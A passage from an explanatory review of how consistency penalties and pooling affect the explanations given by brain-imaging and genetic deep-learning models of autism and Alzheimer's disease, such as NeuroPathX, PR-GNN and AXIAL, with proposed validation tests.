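The similarity penalty pushes the network partway towards that point. It acts on row sums, so genes can still change how a pathway's attention is divided among regions, but it penalizes changes to the total. A strong enough penalty could therefore produce a tidy list of pathways in a model that makes little use of genetic differences between people.

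Wang and colleagues report no MRI-only version and no test that changes the attention weights of the trained model. In *AXIAL*, Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2024) reached an accuracy of 0.856 for Alzheimer's disease using MRI alone, on a sample from the same large Alzheimer's project. The two samples probably overlap a good deal but are not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, they raise the possibility that NeuroPathX's score of 0.827 comes mostly from the scans.

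Running the trained model again with each patient's gene data swapped for another patient's would directly test how much its diagnoses depend on that data. If the diagnoses hardly changed, the pathway rankings would describe a part of the network with little influence on its output.

### When is it right to pool patients?

There is a good statistical argument for making patients' attention values more alike. Suppose noise in the scans and the training makes a patient's attention to a pathway vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the true values differ between patients by only 0.05. The best estimate for one patient then weights the group average by 0.94 and the patient's own measured value by 0.06, which reduces the typical error from 0.20 to about 0.05.

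If the true values instead differ by 0.40, the group average should get a weight of only 0.20, and pooling reduces the error slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18. Keeping the earlier weight of 0.94 would raise the error to 0.38, nearly twice the error without pooling. The right amount of pooling therefore depends on how much patients really differ, which researchers cannot determine from a single scan per person.

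In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts scores on two cognitive tests from the connections between brain regions. They switched off seven brain networks one at a time and ranked them by how much the prediction changed. For 74 people with later scans, typically two years apart, they compared each person's first ranking with that person's later rankings and with other people's.

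| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan | 0.95 |
| Two scans of the same person | 0.61 |
| Scans of different people | 0.47 |

This model was not trained to give different people similar explanations, yet rankings from two different people agreed about three quarters as well as rankings from two scans of the same person. The individual differences in the rankings are real but modest, so a fair amount of pooling across people seems reasonable, at least for this model.

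The same results suggest that agreement across patients may not be a sign of disease. Bhat and colleagues suggest that some of the agreement comes from their method, because a connection between two networks disappears when either one is switched off. The model also explained only 5 to 9 per cent of the variation in test scores, so it may have responded mainly to features that most brains share. Bhat and colleagues recommend checking any claim about individuals against the agreement between mismatched people. A claim about a patient group needs a similar baseline, such as the agreement between patients and controls.

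Pooling also doesn't require a penalty. Averaging 98 patients' matrices after ordinary training would cut noise of 0.20 to about 0.02 if the errors were independent. *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis*, which introduced PR-GNN, objects that averaging cannot make up for unreliable individual results. This objection holds when the network has overfitted, because every patient's matrix may then contain the same errors.

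More data will not help if the assumption of a shared pattern is wrong. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes two similar studies of autism, one with 80 participants and an accuracy of 79 per cent, the other with 964 participants from 16 sites and an accuracy of 60 per cent. A review of 57 studies also found that accuracy fell as samples grew, and suggested that autism's heterogeneity may explain it. Another explanation is that small studies are more likely to report high scores by luck. If heterogeneity is part of the reason, enforcing agreement across patients with autism is risky.

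### Turning agreement up and down

PR-GNN shows the effect of strengthening a consistency penalty. Its data came from 75 autistic children and 43 controls, and it was tested on children held out of training. The table gives the accuracy of four versions, each combining one of two ways of scoring brain regions (TopK or SAGE) with one of two losses that separate the kept regions from the dropped ones (MMD or BCE).

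| Strength of the consistency penalty | TopK, MMD | SAGE, MMD | TopK, BCE | SAGE, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.797 | 0.773 |
| 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.755 |

The penalty barely changes accuracy at strengths up to 0.5. The largest gain, from 0.779 to 0.797, amounts to about two children out of 118. All four versions get worse at a strength of 1.

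The selected regions change much more. The paper shows the 21 regions that one version kept for each of four randomly chosen autistic children. With no penalty, the researchers could rarely find overlap. As they raised the penalty's strength to 0.5, they saw two and then four areas of overlap. They judged this by eye, and four children are too few to measure agreement in the whole group.

The network predicted about equally well with individual patterns and with shared ones, so the children's diagnoses had little influence on which kind it learned, and the penalty determined the result. The paper acknowledges this and presents the penalty's adjustable strength as a way to switch between individual and group-level explanations.

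If a network can use similar regions for all the children without losing accuracy, those regions carry enough information to diagnose autism with that accuracy. They may not be the regions where autism affects the brain, and a different shared set might work just as well. Retraining the network with several random seeds at a penalty strength of 0.5 would show whether the penalty leads to the same regions each time.

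### Measuring agreement instead of enforcing it

AXIAL has no consistency penalty, so any agreement between its attention maps is more informative than agreement enforced by a penalty. The network reads an MRI scan as a series of slices and uses softmax to give each slice a weight. Lozupone and colleagues trained separate networks on slices cut in three directions, then multiplied the three sets of weights to get an attention map of the whole brain. They repeated this for five folds and compared the average weights.

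The averages looked very similar in all five folds. They highlighted the lower, central part of the brain on both sides, where the hippocampus lies. The hippocampus is important for memory and shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. AwareNet, another network trained on the same data, was nearly as accurate (0.832 against 0.856), but its peaks were scattered and changed from fold to fold, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee consistent attention.

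This is better evidence of a shared pattern than NeuroPathX's matching lists, but the comparison is visual, and any two folds share most of their training data. AXIAL's networks also all started from the same pretrained image model, whereas AwareNet started from random weights. That difference may explain part of the contrast between the two.

Consistent averages also don't show that individual patients agree. If half the patients had a peak at slice 10 and the other half at slice 40, every fold's average would have the same two peaks. And because the averages include controls, a slice could receive a high weight because of features that patients and controls share. Plotting patients and controls separately and showing the spread between individuals would help with both problems.

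Lozupone and colleagues tested whether the attended slices are useful. In another network, which classified each slice separately and took a majority vote, they restricted the vote to the range of slices with the most attention. Accuracy rose from 0.804 to 0.843. They also replaced AXIAL's attention with a plain average of all the slices, and its accuracy fell only from 0.856 to 0.836. The attention map identifies informative slices, but AXIAL could make most of its diagnoses without it.

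PIME also tests stability by changing the number of typical patterns (prototypes) that the network learns. On each of two datasets, nine of the ten most important regions stayed the same. PIME reports this as a Jaccard similarity of 90 per cent, but that measure divides the shared regions by all the regions on either list, which gives nine out of 11, or 82 per cent. The regions came from a search for a small set sufficient to keep a person's scan close to the matching prototype. Zhang and colleagues caution that a short list of this kind does not mean the disease is confined to a few regions.

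### Tests that could separate discovery from imposition

**Shuffled labels.** Researchers can randomly reassign the diagnoses, retrain the network with the same penalties and see what changes. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* applies this kind of shuffling to a simpler classifier, repeating the whole analysis 1,000 times, including the step that selects brain regions. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* uses 150 shuffles to test a graph attention network trained on gene activity in blood.

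Both tests compare prediction scores, but testing a consistency penalty also requires comparing the explanations. If NeuroPathX still gave "patients" and "controls" the same top seven pathways after shuffling, the match in the real data would not be evidence about autism. If olfactory transduction stayed on the list, its high rank would probably come from the input data or the network's design.

*Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, a study of 3,335 people, tested whether a network's layered design had produced the hierarchy found among its features. The hierarchy disappeared when the researchers shuffled the connections in the brain graphs, so the design alone was not responsible. The main results also held at several individual sites, which makes differences between scanners a less likely explanation for them.

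A pattern is more credible if it is already visible in the unpenalised network and becomes clearer as the penalty grows than if it appears only under a strong penalty. Wang and colleagues could make this comparison with a model they have already trained. Repeating it with several random seeds would be best, because a change in the ranking could otherwise be due to chance.

A consistency penalty acts only on the people in the training data. If researchers train two networks on separate cohorts, the penalty does not force the networks to agree with each other. Researchers could even run this test within the Alzheimer's data by splitting the 438 people into two halves of 219, training a network on each half, and comparing the top pathways. The ten folds cannot replace this test, because any two of the training sets share about eight ninths of their people.

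Removing the seven top pathways from the trained model's input would show whether its diagnoses depend on them, if the effect is compared with that of removing seven random pathways of similar size. Retraining the model after the removal would instead test whether the remaining data contain the same information. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* uses retraining to compare explanation methods. Accuracy fell fastest when the researchers removed the connections ranked highest by a gradient method, while LIME's ranking was not much better than a random one. On NeuroPathX's autism data, the model correctly diagnoses only about eight more people than the simplest rule does, so a removal test would have little room to show an effect. The Alzheimer's data would be a better choice.

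Researchers could test this with artificial cohorts that combine real genetic and MRI data with invented diagnoses. In one cohort, every patient's diagnosis would depend on the same pathway and brain region. In another, half the patients' diagnoses would depend on one pathway and half on a different one. Training a model on each cohort at several penalty strengths would show how much the penalty helps when patients share a mechanism, and at what strength it starts to merge two subtypes into one. A reviewer of NeuroPathX pointed out that it does not account for autism subtypes, and Wang and colleagues replied that extending it to capture this variation was a key direction for future work.
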